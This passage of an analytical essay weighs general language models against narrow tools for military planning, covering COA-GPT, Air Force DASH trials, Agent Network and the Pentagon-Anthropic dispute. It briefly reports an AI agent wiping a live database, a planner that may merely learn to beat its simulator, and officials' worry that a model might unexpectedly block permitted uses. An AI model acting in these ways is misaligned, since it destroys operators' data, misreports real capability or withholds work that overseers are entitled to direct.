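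COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because each unit followed a single order from start to finish. The total score doesn't show how much these losses matter, since plans that few commanders would call equal can score the same. For example, a plan that gets 12 units across, destroys 14 enemy units and loses six of its own scores 200 points, as does one that gets 12 across, destroys 11 and loses three.

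The result most relevant to the dispute with narrow systems is that COA-GPT needed no simulated battles to prepare, while the strongest earlier method, a program that learned by trial and error, needed 112,000 to master this one scenario. Goecks and Waytowich write that COA-GPT adapts to new forces and terrain without retraining. This follows from the design, since staff can type in a different list of units. But they tested it on only one battlefield, against an enemy that held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, so they did not show that its plans would be good on another battlefield.

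A team at Zhengzhou University has since built a more demanding test. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for safe routes for bombers, another estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and time, and a third writes a timed plan for the bombers and their escorts. A rule-based checker sends back impossible orders, such as firing more missiles than an aircraft carries, for repair. The system then tests the finished plan in a simulator against an enemy that predicts where the bombers are heading and moves its defences. The plan's score is its success rate minus one penalty for losses and ammunition use and another for straying from the planned routes. This score can guide the next round of planning.

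The planner succeeded in 61 percent of runs. General models writing the plan alone did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded in about 49 percent, GLM-5 in 13 percent and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in under 3 percent.

These scores depend heavily on the simulated enemy. On the easier setting, Qwen's plans succeeded 4 percent of the time against the predicting enemy and 67 percent against one controlled by GLM-5. The GLM-5 results are all multiples of one third, which suggests very few runs, but the gap is still wide enough to be a concern when a model revises its plans until they pass in a simulator. The model may only be getting better at beating that simulator's version of the enemy.

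The experiment also offers some support for narrow systems. The team trained a small general model on records from the simulator to predict the bombers' movements. Its average error was 0.18, compared with 0.95 for the best general model without that training and 6.05 for a model from the same family with four times as many weights.

### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has directly compared human and machine planning in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each round, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In May 2026 the Air Force chained several tools together in a related trial called MASH.

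| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Battle management decisions | Not published | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially "on par" with people, but some plans were not viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan across air, sea, space and cyber | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
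| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one captain's account | Analysis still under way |

In DASH 2, seven teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force, watched human crews at work and then built their tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance". It added that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

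Days later, Major General Robert Claude, who has no connection with the AI model, was less positive. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him telling reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when it might not detect its target, a flaw that an officer skimming a list could easily miss.

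Breaking Defense calculates that the software wrote plans 400 times faster than people did, but someone still has to check them. If an officer needs two minutes for each of the ten plans, checking takes 20 minutes, longer than the human crew took to write its three. The officer could save time by checking only the top-ranked plan, but would then be trusting the software's ranking. Nobody is going to read every solution when there are 6,000 for 20 problems, or 300 per problem.

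Advocates now quote a figure from DASH 3, in which seven teams again took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best tool's plans were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent for people's plans. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against a typical human result, when the average tool would have been a fairer match.

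The conditions were hard on the people too. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered under stress. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reworked every spreadsheet in the same material and translated the written passages into a form its software could use, preparation that a headquarters in a real war may not have anyone to do.

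Weather is a more serious gap. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced events such as airfield closures by hand. Weather had caused the error that General Claude described in DASH 2, and the 97 percent result gives little reason to think the developers had solved that cloud problem. The trial also did not test whether a plan might widen a war, which researchers have studied in separate war games.

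Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which seems a fair summary of what the trials support.

These experiments support the case for general systems less than people assume. They used what the Air Force calls microservices, each built for one function. Some probably contained language models, since Ohlund discussed the risk of those models inventing things, but a tool that only matches weapons to targets is still narrow. MASH took the use of specialised tools further. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), each run joined three purpose-built tools, often from different companies, through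 software that passed data between them. An advocate of narrow systems could present the whole series as a success for specialised tools that developers can build quickly.

The Air Force is now moving towards problems where a general model ought to have more of an advantage. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says of a later DASH round that crews will increasingly face ambiguous situations with no perfect answer. But nobody can publish a clean percentage of workable plans for such problems.

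### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in the January strategy. Its AI agents are meant to do more than answer officers' questions. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as contractors, and the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners.

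The department stresses that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and a person makes each decision. But the agents determine what that person sees, and a commander can reject a bad option far more easily than notice that a good one is missing. If the agents omit a report that a suspected barracks now houses refugees, the commander will still believe it is a barracks.

The announcement gave no accuracy figures. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects and had said nothing about their status. Agent Network is therefore better evidence of the Pentagon's goals than of agents' capabilities.

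Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* collected opinions on that second question. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, had argued that a language model performs a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it must make errors on tasks that need more. This is true of a model that answers in one go. But the limit is less damaging than it sounds, because a model can do more calculation by writing out its working and can use ordinary software to plan a route or calculate fuel.

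Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But Pashkov cited a company whose agent wiped a live database, and saw the danger in a confident, unsupervised agent. A Pentagon intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but admitted that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

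### Fluent errors, varying advice and constant updates

A language model's wrong answers can be as polished as its right ones. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark in which leading models' answers to short factual questions were false between 27 and 85 percent of the time. They worry that officers will be less likely to check output that contains precise coordinates and a neat order of priority. The benchmark, from 2025, tests recall without reference documents, whereas a planning tool can work from documents the staff supply. The DASH 3 tools worked from such documents, and Ohlund's team saw no invented facts.

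Supplying documents deals with invented facts, but not with omitted ones. In DASH 2, the infrared weapon and the target were presumably real, but the plan failed to account for the clouds. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a conference at which Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programmes, suggested limiting what the service asks of AI, at least at first, so that officers still have a feel for what the answer should look like. This is sensible, because officers are poorly placed to check a plan that none of them would have thought of, but it gives up a good part of what a general system was for.

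Advice can also change from one run to the next. StarCraft II has little randomness, so Goecks and Waytowich attribute most of the variation in COA-GPT's scores to differences between the plans it produced from the same instructions. Supporters reply that variety is useful in planning, because doctrine calls for distinct courses of action and a staff can generate twenty, simulate them all and keep the best. In the COA-GPT experiment, human comments also reduced the variation in scores. This argument applies to choosing among options but not to judgements of fact. An officer who asks whether a convoy is military is not helped by hearing "yes" and later "no" with no new information in between. Asking several times would at least expose the disagreement, but staff may not think to do so.

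Updates are the hardest of the three to defend. The department argues that models get "smarter and more robust every day", so using an old one is itself a risk. It also wants systems built from replaceable parts, which should let an army go back to the previous model if the new one performs worse. But Huang and colleagues' results show how much a change of model can matter. In their simulator, Gemini's plans worked about half the time and Qwen's almost never did, though both are capable general models. Kane and Chaudhry add that officers will stop using a model if nobody has worked out how it fails, in which case fielding it quickly will have gained nothing.

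An army can use a general model without replacing it every month. It could keep the same weights for a whole campaign and give the model each morning's reports as text, including the three known sightings of a new decoy. The army would miss any improvements in newer models, but its officers would have time to learn how the one they have behaves.

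## The case that neither kind can replace a commander's judgement

Supporters of narrow systems and supporters of general ones both assume that better software will give commanders better advice. Other writers think that neither kind can do the most important part of command. Most accept that AI has uses in war, but they disagree about why it cannot do this part.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

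*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) starts from the kind of reasoning that command requires. Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reasoning. In one hypothetical case, a drone shows enemy air defence guns arriving beside a bridge.

- **Deduction** draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. The bridge can hold any vehicle under 60 tonnes and the enemy's tanks weigh 45, so it can hold one of their tanks.
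- **Induction** generalises from past cases. The enemy has moved guns to a bridge 20 times before, and on 17 of those occasions tanks crossed within two days, so tanks will probably cross here.
- **Abduction** works back from a puzzling fact to an explanation. This time the guns are in plain view and there are no fuel lorries nearby. Perhaps the enemy wants everyone to watch the bridge while the tanks cross at a ford upstream.

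The guess about the ford may be wrong, but it could not have come from the record of 20 bridges. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) distinguish weak abduction (coming up with a hypothesis) from strong abduction (picking the best of several). A commander needs both, because someone has to think of the ford and then decide whether it explains the guns better than carelessness by the battery commander does.

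Hunter and Bowen's argument has four steps:

1. War demands decisions based on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can stand in for the other.
4. So more data and more computing power will not fit machine learning for command, whether tactical or strategic.

In the example, another hundred bridge crossings would give a better estimate than 17 in 20, but they would still all be bridge crossings.

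Hunter and Bowen also think that AI's victories at chess and Go are weak evidence of how it would perform in war. They call undecidability the biggest hurdle, and cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering that implies no program can work out the winner from every possible position. This argument is weaker than the one about abduction, because no general could work out every position either, and a commander only needs a good enough answer to the current position.

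### Whether language models can do it

The journal received Hunter and Bowen's paper less than four weeks before the release of ChatGPT. They use "narrow AI" as another name for machine learning, and they say that general AI, by which they mean something close to a human mind, exists only in science fiction. A language model is therefore narrow by their definition, and they haven't exempted it from their argument. In *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, an episode of the podcast Angry Planet, they made the same case against the command software that the defence companies Palantir and Anduril are now selling.

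But a current language model can suggest that the guns are part of a feint when asked why they are in plain view. It is doing either abduction or something that produces similar results.

Floridi and colleagues hold that a language model's output only looks like abduction. A model trained on the many explanations people have written learns what an explanation usually contains. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it mentions the battery and the thick oil, then settles on the battery, because people generally end such answers by naming the most likely cause. It cannot check the battery itself. It also tends to offer an explanation when it should say that there isn't enough information, a tendency they call "over-abduction". The guns in the earlier example may be there for no reason that matters.

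Erik Larson, whose book prompted Hunter and Bowen's paper, took a similar view of an older technique. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he says that Bayesian networks, which calculate probable causes from observed effects, are "variants of induction". But if every explanation from a machine counts as induction, however good it is, then no result can refute step 2, and step 2 no longer predicts what the machine will get wrong. How a system learned is also a separate question from what it can do afterwards, and models that learned largely from existing text have since proved theorems that no text contained.

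Whether models explain things well therefore has to be tested. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on 27 sets of problems. On one set of everyday stories, the models averaged 84.5 percent when they chose from supplied explanations and 38.2 percent when they had to write their own. Part of that gap may come from the marking, since another model compared each written answer with a single reference explanation and could have marked a sensible alternative wrong.

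Their test of attribution is closer to intelligence work, where an officer has to revise a judgement as new reports contradict it. Each model had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks, giving an answer after each of four to six instalments of evidence. In 78.5 percent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The published scores imply that 326 runs began with a wrong answer and that only seven of those ended with the right one.

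None of the eight models was among the strongest available, and Salimi and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum. People also cling to first impressions, but none took the same test. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that most earlier studies found people consistently better than models at abduction. However, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no widely adopted way to define or measure the skill, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

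On this evidence, step 2 is too strong a claim about language models. They can propose explanations, though some are bad at giving one up. That is a serious fault in an adviser, but developers can work on it, and Hunter and Bowen needed to show a limit that no amount of work would remove.

Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College accepts their first step but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that AI is particularly valuable for supporting abduction. In his example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They set the software to look for radio signals and supply lorries that would fit either explanation, and it refines its assessment as reports come in.

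Pfaff invented this example, so it is an illustration, not evidence. The soldiers come up with the hypotheses, while the software detects the anomaly and gathers evidence. Hunter and Bowen could accept much of this division of work. A language model could add hypotheses to the soldiers' own, which would help as long as someone rejected the bad ones.

Brenner (2025), a later sceptic, avoids the dispute about logic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts, but argues that it "cannot be relied on for judgment" because the data needed to avoid surprise is often missing or corrupted, adversaries will try to fool the software, and politicians will still bend intelligence to suit themselves. This case is harder to answer, because if no report mentions the ford, a system that is better at reading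 reports may guess that there is one but cannot know that tanks are heading for it.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) takes an economic approach, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes both recognising a tank in a photograph and forecasting an attack. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives their everyday example, in which a machine can predict rain but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

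Predictions require good data to make and clear judgement to use, so both become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that both are often scarce in war, so armed forces that rely more on AI will depend more on people.

The decision whether to bomb the bridge divides up like this:

| Part | Question at the bridge | What a narrow system could do | What a general system could do |
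|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What is there? | Mark guns and lorries in drone video | Find mentions of the bridge in prisoner interviews and intercepted calls |
| Prediction | Will tanks cross tonight? | Estimate the chance from earlier crossings | Suggest other explanations, such as a feint, and what would distinguish them |
| Judgement | Is stopping them worth cutting off the hospital on the far bank? | Apply weights that someone has already set | Set out the considerations on each side and recommend an answer |
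| Action | Strike or wait? | Send the approved order to an aircraft | Draft the order and a message to allies |

A prediction alone can't settle whether to strike a bridge, because the decision also depends on how much harm each outcome would do. Suppose the staff score the harm from a tank crossing at 100 and the harm from destroying the bridge at 40, and are sure that a strike would stop the tanks. Striking is worth it if the chance of a crossing, multiplied by 100, is more than 40, so the threshold is 40 percent. The software puts the chance at 70 percent, which justifies a strike. Then the commander points out that the army's own brigade needs the bridge next week, which raises the harm from destroying it to 80. The threshold rises to 80 percent, so a strike is no longer worth it, even though the predicted chance of a crossing is still 70 percent.

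Somebody always chooses those numbers, as the researchers did when they scored COA-GPT's battle plans. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) warns against relying too heavily on quantitative measures, using COA-GPT as the main example.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can sometimes make the judgement in advance. An army might decide once that its guns should hit any floating military bridge with tanks on it and no civilians nearby, and software could then apply that rule many times. Such a rule would be poorly suited to a town bridge that serves a hospital.

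In "Prediction and Judgment", Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay expect AI to do best where data is plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Intelligence and planning usually have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines have to work together. They expect mistakes such as targeting errors where the goal is clear but the data is poor. This is a problem for supporters of narrow systems, because specifying a task precisely doesn't supply the missing data.

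Although the targeting cell in the Maven exercises had only 20 people, Goldfarb and Lindsay could still argue that AI makes people more important, because each of the 20 now has far more to decide. At the pace of the war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, five minutes' thought for each target would take 28 hours. But when AI makes predictions easier to produce, an army can also respond by thinking less about each one. The economic argument gives armed forces a reason to invest in judgement, but it doesn't show that they will.

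It is also hard to leave all the judgement to humans, because even a ranked list of bridges reflects a view about what matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that the open question for any AI is who makes the judgements and when. The kind of system affects how easily an officer can inspect those judgements. If the developers of a narrow ranking tool wrote down its weights, an officer can read how much it counts distance against risk to civilians. A language model's recommendation to strike also reflects a trade-off between destroying the tanks and protecting the hospital, but nobody wrote down the weights, and they may change when someone rewords the question.

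In The National Interest, they blame Russia's intelligence failures in Ukraine in 2022 more on the insularity of its leaders than on poor data. They add that better resupply could not have made up for the failure, before the invasion, to plan for determined resistance. A planning model that started from the Kremlin's assumptions would probably have improved the invasion's supply without correcting that failure.

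### Orientation is more than a step

John Boyd, an American air force officer, devised the OODA loop, which military writers often use to describe how people observe, orient, decide and act. Many readers take its lesson to be that the faster side wins. Goldfarb and Lindsay match prediction to the "orient" step, which would make that step a good candidate for automation.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reads Boyd's "orientation" as including cultural traditions and past experience as well as new information and the work of making sense of it. Orientation shapes what people observe, how they decide and how they act, and the results then reshape it. Suppose two commanders watch the same video of guns in plain view. One, who has fought this enemy before, asks for pictures of the ford, while the other sees an easy target. Their orientation has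 led them to look for different things. On this reading, automating the "orient" step also changes the other three.

Johnson concludes that machine prediction cannot be kept firmly separate from human judgement, because tired officers under pressure defer to software that has also determined what they see. He therefore doubts that restricting AI to tactical tasks would contain its effects. For example, a battalion's software might recommend destroying a bridge for sound local reasons when an allied government is about to evacuate its citizens across it.

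Boyd's loop is a weak basis for claims about what machines cannot do. Johnson reports that critics have called it pseudoscience, but defends it as a helpful analogy that Boyd never meant as a tested model. An analogy can help a staff notice something it has overlooked, but it can't establish the limits of a technology. Johnson's picture of AI as static and cut off from its surroundings describes the detectors of 2022 better than it describes a language model that is given each morning's reports, including the political ones.

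A language model arguably has an orientation of a sort, because its training makes some readings of a report more likely than others. But this is a weak argument for automating the step. An army forms its commanders' orientation over whole careers, through schools, exercises and postings, while the model's comes from a company whose customers are mostly not soldiers. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, the model's orientation could also change in the middle of a campaign.

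Johnson's boldest claim is that AI cannot effectively, reliably or safely complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. This fits poorly with his own examples of useful AI work, such as monitoring several data feeds at once and highlighting unexpected patterns. He also makes the more defensible argument that commanders should not hand planning tasks to AI unless they know exactly where the AI's work ends and their own begins.

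### Ability, checking and responsibility

Writers on this side of the debate often conflate three claims: that a machine cannot make the judgement, that nobody can check whether it judged well, and that a person ought to answer for the result. Hunter and Bowen's remark on Angry Planet that "Targeting things is a command decision" could mean any of these. The difference matters because progress in AI can disprove the first claim without disproving the other two.

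In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) explains that a plan, or an assessment of what the enemy intends, is harder to check than an identified target. An operator can look at a photograph and see whether the software has really found a tank, but the merits of a plan or assessment may remain in dispute even after the event. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have succeeded by coincidence. For example, if a commander bombs a bridge and no tanks come, the strike may have stopped them, or they may never have been coming.

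Plans that people write are also hard to check. Commanders often take advice from staff officers that they cannot verify, relying on the officers' training, their record and the chance to question them. The difficulty of checking therefore counts against AI only if these substitutes work less well for a machine. There is some reason to think that questioning does. An officer who favours the ford theory can be cross-examined about it, though officers also rationalise. A language model will give reasons too, but Salimi and colleagues do not treat a model's written reasoning as a faithful record of how it reached its answer.

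Pfaff proposes assessing how well the people and software together fit their surroundings, rather than assessing the model alone. He would look at whether the combined system presents the relevant facts clearly, produces plausible explanations and improves with feedback. These criteria describe what a commander needs better than an accuracy score does. But someone still has to decide which explanations were plausible, and the approach doesn't make the feedback about the bridge any clearer.

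The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on what machines can do, because a court could not punish a model, even one that chose targets better than any general. Johnson discusses a "digital triage assistant" that NATO's transformation command and Johns Hopkins University were developing to help decide which of the wounded to treat first. He asks who would be responsible if its ranking contributed to a death. Holding the commander responsible is fair only if the commander had a real chance to find out what was wrong with the advice.

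That condition applies to both narrow and general systems. It is harder to meet when a general system writes a fluent assessment of the bridge that leaves out the hospital than when an officer uses a detector and knows it only marks guns.

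## The case for combining general models with narrow tools

Before a commander decides, someone has to find last night's reports, count shells, check a road and write up the results. No single kind of software is best at all of these tasks, so some writers want armed forces to choose the software for each task within one system. Narrow tools would detect, calculate and schedule, while a general model would retrieve and summarise documents and answer questions.

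Maven already works roughly this way. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, says Claude sat "on top" of existing programs in the Pentagon's classified software. It worked more like a chatbot than an agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the general model's part to stay small. They think "scoped AI applications" can solve the planning problems they studied without a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM" doing everything.

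### From the question to the screen

Suppose a supply officer asks whether the artillery battery at the river can fire all its missions tomorrow and, if not, how to resupply it fastest. It will need 300 shells and has 180, so the right answer is to send 120 more by a road that is open. A combined system might reach that answer in seven steps, and any of them can go wrong.

| Step | Component | What it should do | How it could go wrong |
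|---|---|---|---|
| Read the question | General model | Identify the battery and the hours the officer means | Picks the wrong one of two batteries near the river |
| Choose the tools | General model | Call the stock database, forecaster, road detector and route planner | Skips the road detector |
| Look up the stock | Database | Return 180 shells | Returns a count from before the battery last fired |
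| Forecast the need | Narrow calculator | Turn tomorrow's planned targets into 300 shells | Assumes a normal day when an attack is due |
| Check the roads | Narrow image detector | Find damage in the latest drone pictures | Misses a crater in shadow |
| Plan the delivery | Narrow route planner | Find the fastest safe route for 120 shells | Sends the lorry within range of enemy guns that are not on its map |
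| Write the answer | General model | Report the shortfall, the route and any doubts | Leaves out a warning that the stock count is a day old |

The advantage of this arrangement is that testers can check the software that does the arithmetic and routing against known answers. If the system keeps a log, an officer whose lorry went to the wrong place can also find out whether the stock count or the route was wrong. A language model that did the whole job would leave only its own explanation, which is a less reliable record.

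But the general model still reads the question, chooses the tools and writes the answer. A mistake in any of these steps can make the answer wrong even if everything else works correctly.

### Ammunition for the guns

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose ammunition resupply as one of two case studies because Maven had made it more urgent. Guns that receive targets faster also run out of shells faster. Staff forecast what each unit will need, collect reports of what it has, write an order and plan the delivery. The units' reports, which should cover up to the next 72 hours, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

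Under the proposal, Maven would make the forecast from the targets it already holds. Units would report their stocks digitally, which an Army project called LOG TAK is trying to make possible. The software would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. A route planner like those parcel companies use would then turn the order into a delivery plan within minutes. Staff could react sooner, or use the time saved to compare more plans.

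The parcel comparison is good for scheduling but weaker for choosing roads. UPS does not deliver off-road or under fire, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede, although Army engineers are working on maps that include threats. An enemy who notices that lorries always take the fastest road could also mine it, a risk parcel companies have no experience of.

### The air tasking cycle

The other case study, the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes, is much larger and routinely involves hundreds of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look at four kinds of work within it.

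| Work | Hours before the flying day | What staff do now | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing targets | 60 to 36 | Reconcile spreadsheets and slides from different headquarters | Everyone works from one live list, and software makes the slides |
| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Contact squadrons to learn what is available | Software gathers the information, but experienced planners still choose |
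| Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, together with choosing weapons | Fit aircraft, crews and tankers to missions | A scheduling program drafts the whole plan |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Add call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Software fills these in, and a language model may help write the notes for pilots |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the largest time savings in listing targets, allocating aircraft and writing orders. Allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours, by their reading of an Air Force dissertation. A program could draft the plan in minutes, and people might need a few hours to review and correct it. They think this would justify revisiting the 72-hour timeline, but do not propose a new figure.

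Faster allocation would also make it easier to change a plan late. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day, and a few dozen new priorities after that can disrupt the whole plan, because moving one aircraft means finding another for its old mission, then another tanker, and so on. One of the two authors saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A scheduling program could work out these further changes and offer planners options.

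Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons or plan individual missions. An Air Force trial in which software picked an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day supports their caution.

Neither proposed system exists, so all of these gains are expectations based on the XVIII Airborne Corps' experience with artillery targeting and on what delivery companies do every day. Most of the gains would come from shared data and scheduling software. The language model would have modest jobs, such as preparing versions of the orders that leave out details an ally may not see. The case studies therefore support a combined system in which the general part does rather little, and a critic of language models could accept most of it.

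Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list the risks. Research links heavy reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking. Officers may stop cross-checking reports because they assume the software has already done it. A detector can fail on unfamiliar terrain, and it can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. Leaders who see how fast the software moves information may cut time and staff for decisions that still need people. Those cuts would leave too few people to do the work by hand if the software failed.

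### The missing records

The main obstacle in both cases is access to data about the military's own forces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, but the squadron itself keeps the records of which pilots are qualified to use that missile. Unless those records are in the system, someone has to call the squadron and ask, even if the software uses a better language model.

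Squadrons and depots hold on to such records because they worry that outsiders will misread the data or find mistakes in it. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing 20 years ago, and since then the department has become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of its units. It has made little progress in sharing data on truck drivers, spare parts and shells. The January 2026 AI strategy again orders every part of the department to open up its data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are hopeful because senior support has never been stronger, but the uneven progress of the past 20 years is a reason to be less hopeful than they are.

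### How errors combine

Khlaaf and West warn that errors build up along a chain of algorithms, and this is true even when every component is very accurate. If an answer depends on four independent steps, each right 98 percent of the time, all four will be right about 92 percent of the time (0.98 to the fourth power). For the whole chain to be right 98 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

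In practice the steps affect each other, which can help reveal errors. If the forecasting tool overestimates demand at 30,000 shells instead of 300, the route planner will find no lorry that can carry them, and someone will investigate.

An outdated record is more dangerous when several steps use it. Suppose the record shows that the battery at the river has 180 shells, but it has fired 100 since its last report and has only 80 left. The draft order, the delivery plan and the written summary will all show that it needs 120 more, when it needs 220. An officer may be reassured that the three match, but they match because they all started from 180. If two independent counts were each wrong 2 percent of the time, both would be wrong only 0.04 percent of the time, so their agreement would be evidence that they were right. Three tools that read the same count would all be wrong 2 percent of the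 time.

People can die when a military relies on outdated records, as reportedly happened at the school in Minab, Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how this can happen with spreadsheets. A headquarters working from an old copy could bomb a building that has since been moved from the target list to the no-strike list because of new information.

The proposed remedy is a single live record that everyone shares. This would get rid of old copies, but it would also remove a warning sign, because a difference between two headquarters' lists can prompt someone to ask which is right. With one shared list, a mistake looks the same everywhere, and an enemy who altered it would mislead every user at once. A shared record therefore needs regular checks against something outside it, such as a fresh photograph or a call to the battery.

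### The general model still chooses

Critics can object that a combined system is no easier to vouch for than the general model inside it, because the model chooses which tools to run and what to leave out of the answer. In the resupply example, the stock database and the route planner could both work perfectly, but the lorry would still arrive at a broken bridge if the model never called the road detector. If the model picks the right tools 90 percent of the time, even flawless tools will give the officer a properly supported answer only about 90 percent of the time. A safety case for the system would therefore have to cover the model's choices as well as the tools' test results.

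For common requests, engineers can fix the workflow so that the general model doesn't choose which tools to run. The system would run the same four tools in the same order for every resupply question, for example, and the general model would only read the question and write up the results. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a similar design, in which state-controlled software sends each task to a model or tool, and no model's output can trigger an attack by itself. The paper reports no experiments and withholds the working details as trade secrets, so it describes what such a design should do but doesn't show how well it would work.

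Fixed workflows work well for questions that staff ask every day. They don't help with unexpected questions, which were the main reason to want a general model. An army could allow both fixed workflows and open-ended questions, and mark on the screen which kind of answer the officer is reading.

Separate checkers can also reduce errors. A simple program can confirm that the numbers in the summary match the tools' results, that an order does not exceed the depot's stock, and that no record is older than a set limit, such as six hours. The Zhengzhou planner described earlier used such a checker to send back impossible orders. If a checker caught half the errors in the four-step chain, the share of correct answers would rise from 92 to 96 percent.

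A rule-based program can only enforce rules that someone has written. It can check that every strike proposal includes the date of the no-strike list, but it won't detect a missing fact that nobody thought to require. A second language model might catch the omission, but it may miss the same things as the first, especially if both come from the same company or use the same records.

These two replies considerably weaken the objection for routine work, but it still holds for unusual requests, where the system warrants about as much confidence as its general model.

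### Limits on use and the Anthropic dispute

Supporters of combined systems also argue that an army can replace a general model that turns out badly. Wei and Shu describe several ways a supplier can shape military decisions without giving orders. Even without bad intentions, it can build restrictions into the model, update it in ways that alter its recommendations, withdraw it, or hide the reasons for a refusal. Users may also gradually adjust their expectations to what the product will do.

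The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic would not lift them, while the Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes". Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it intended neither use.

The Pentagon's case was partly practical. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that both categories had large grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Another argument is that authority should rest with the state because the state, not the supplier, is legally accountable for what its armed forces do.

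Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly. If the Pentagon planned neither use, the limits might have had little effect on its work, though that depends on how many uses fell in a grey area.

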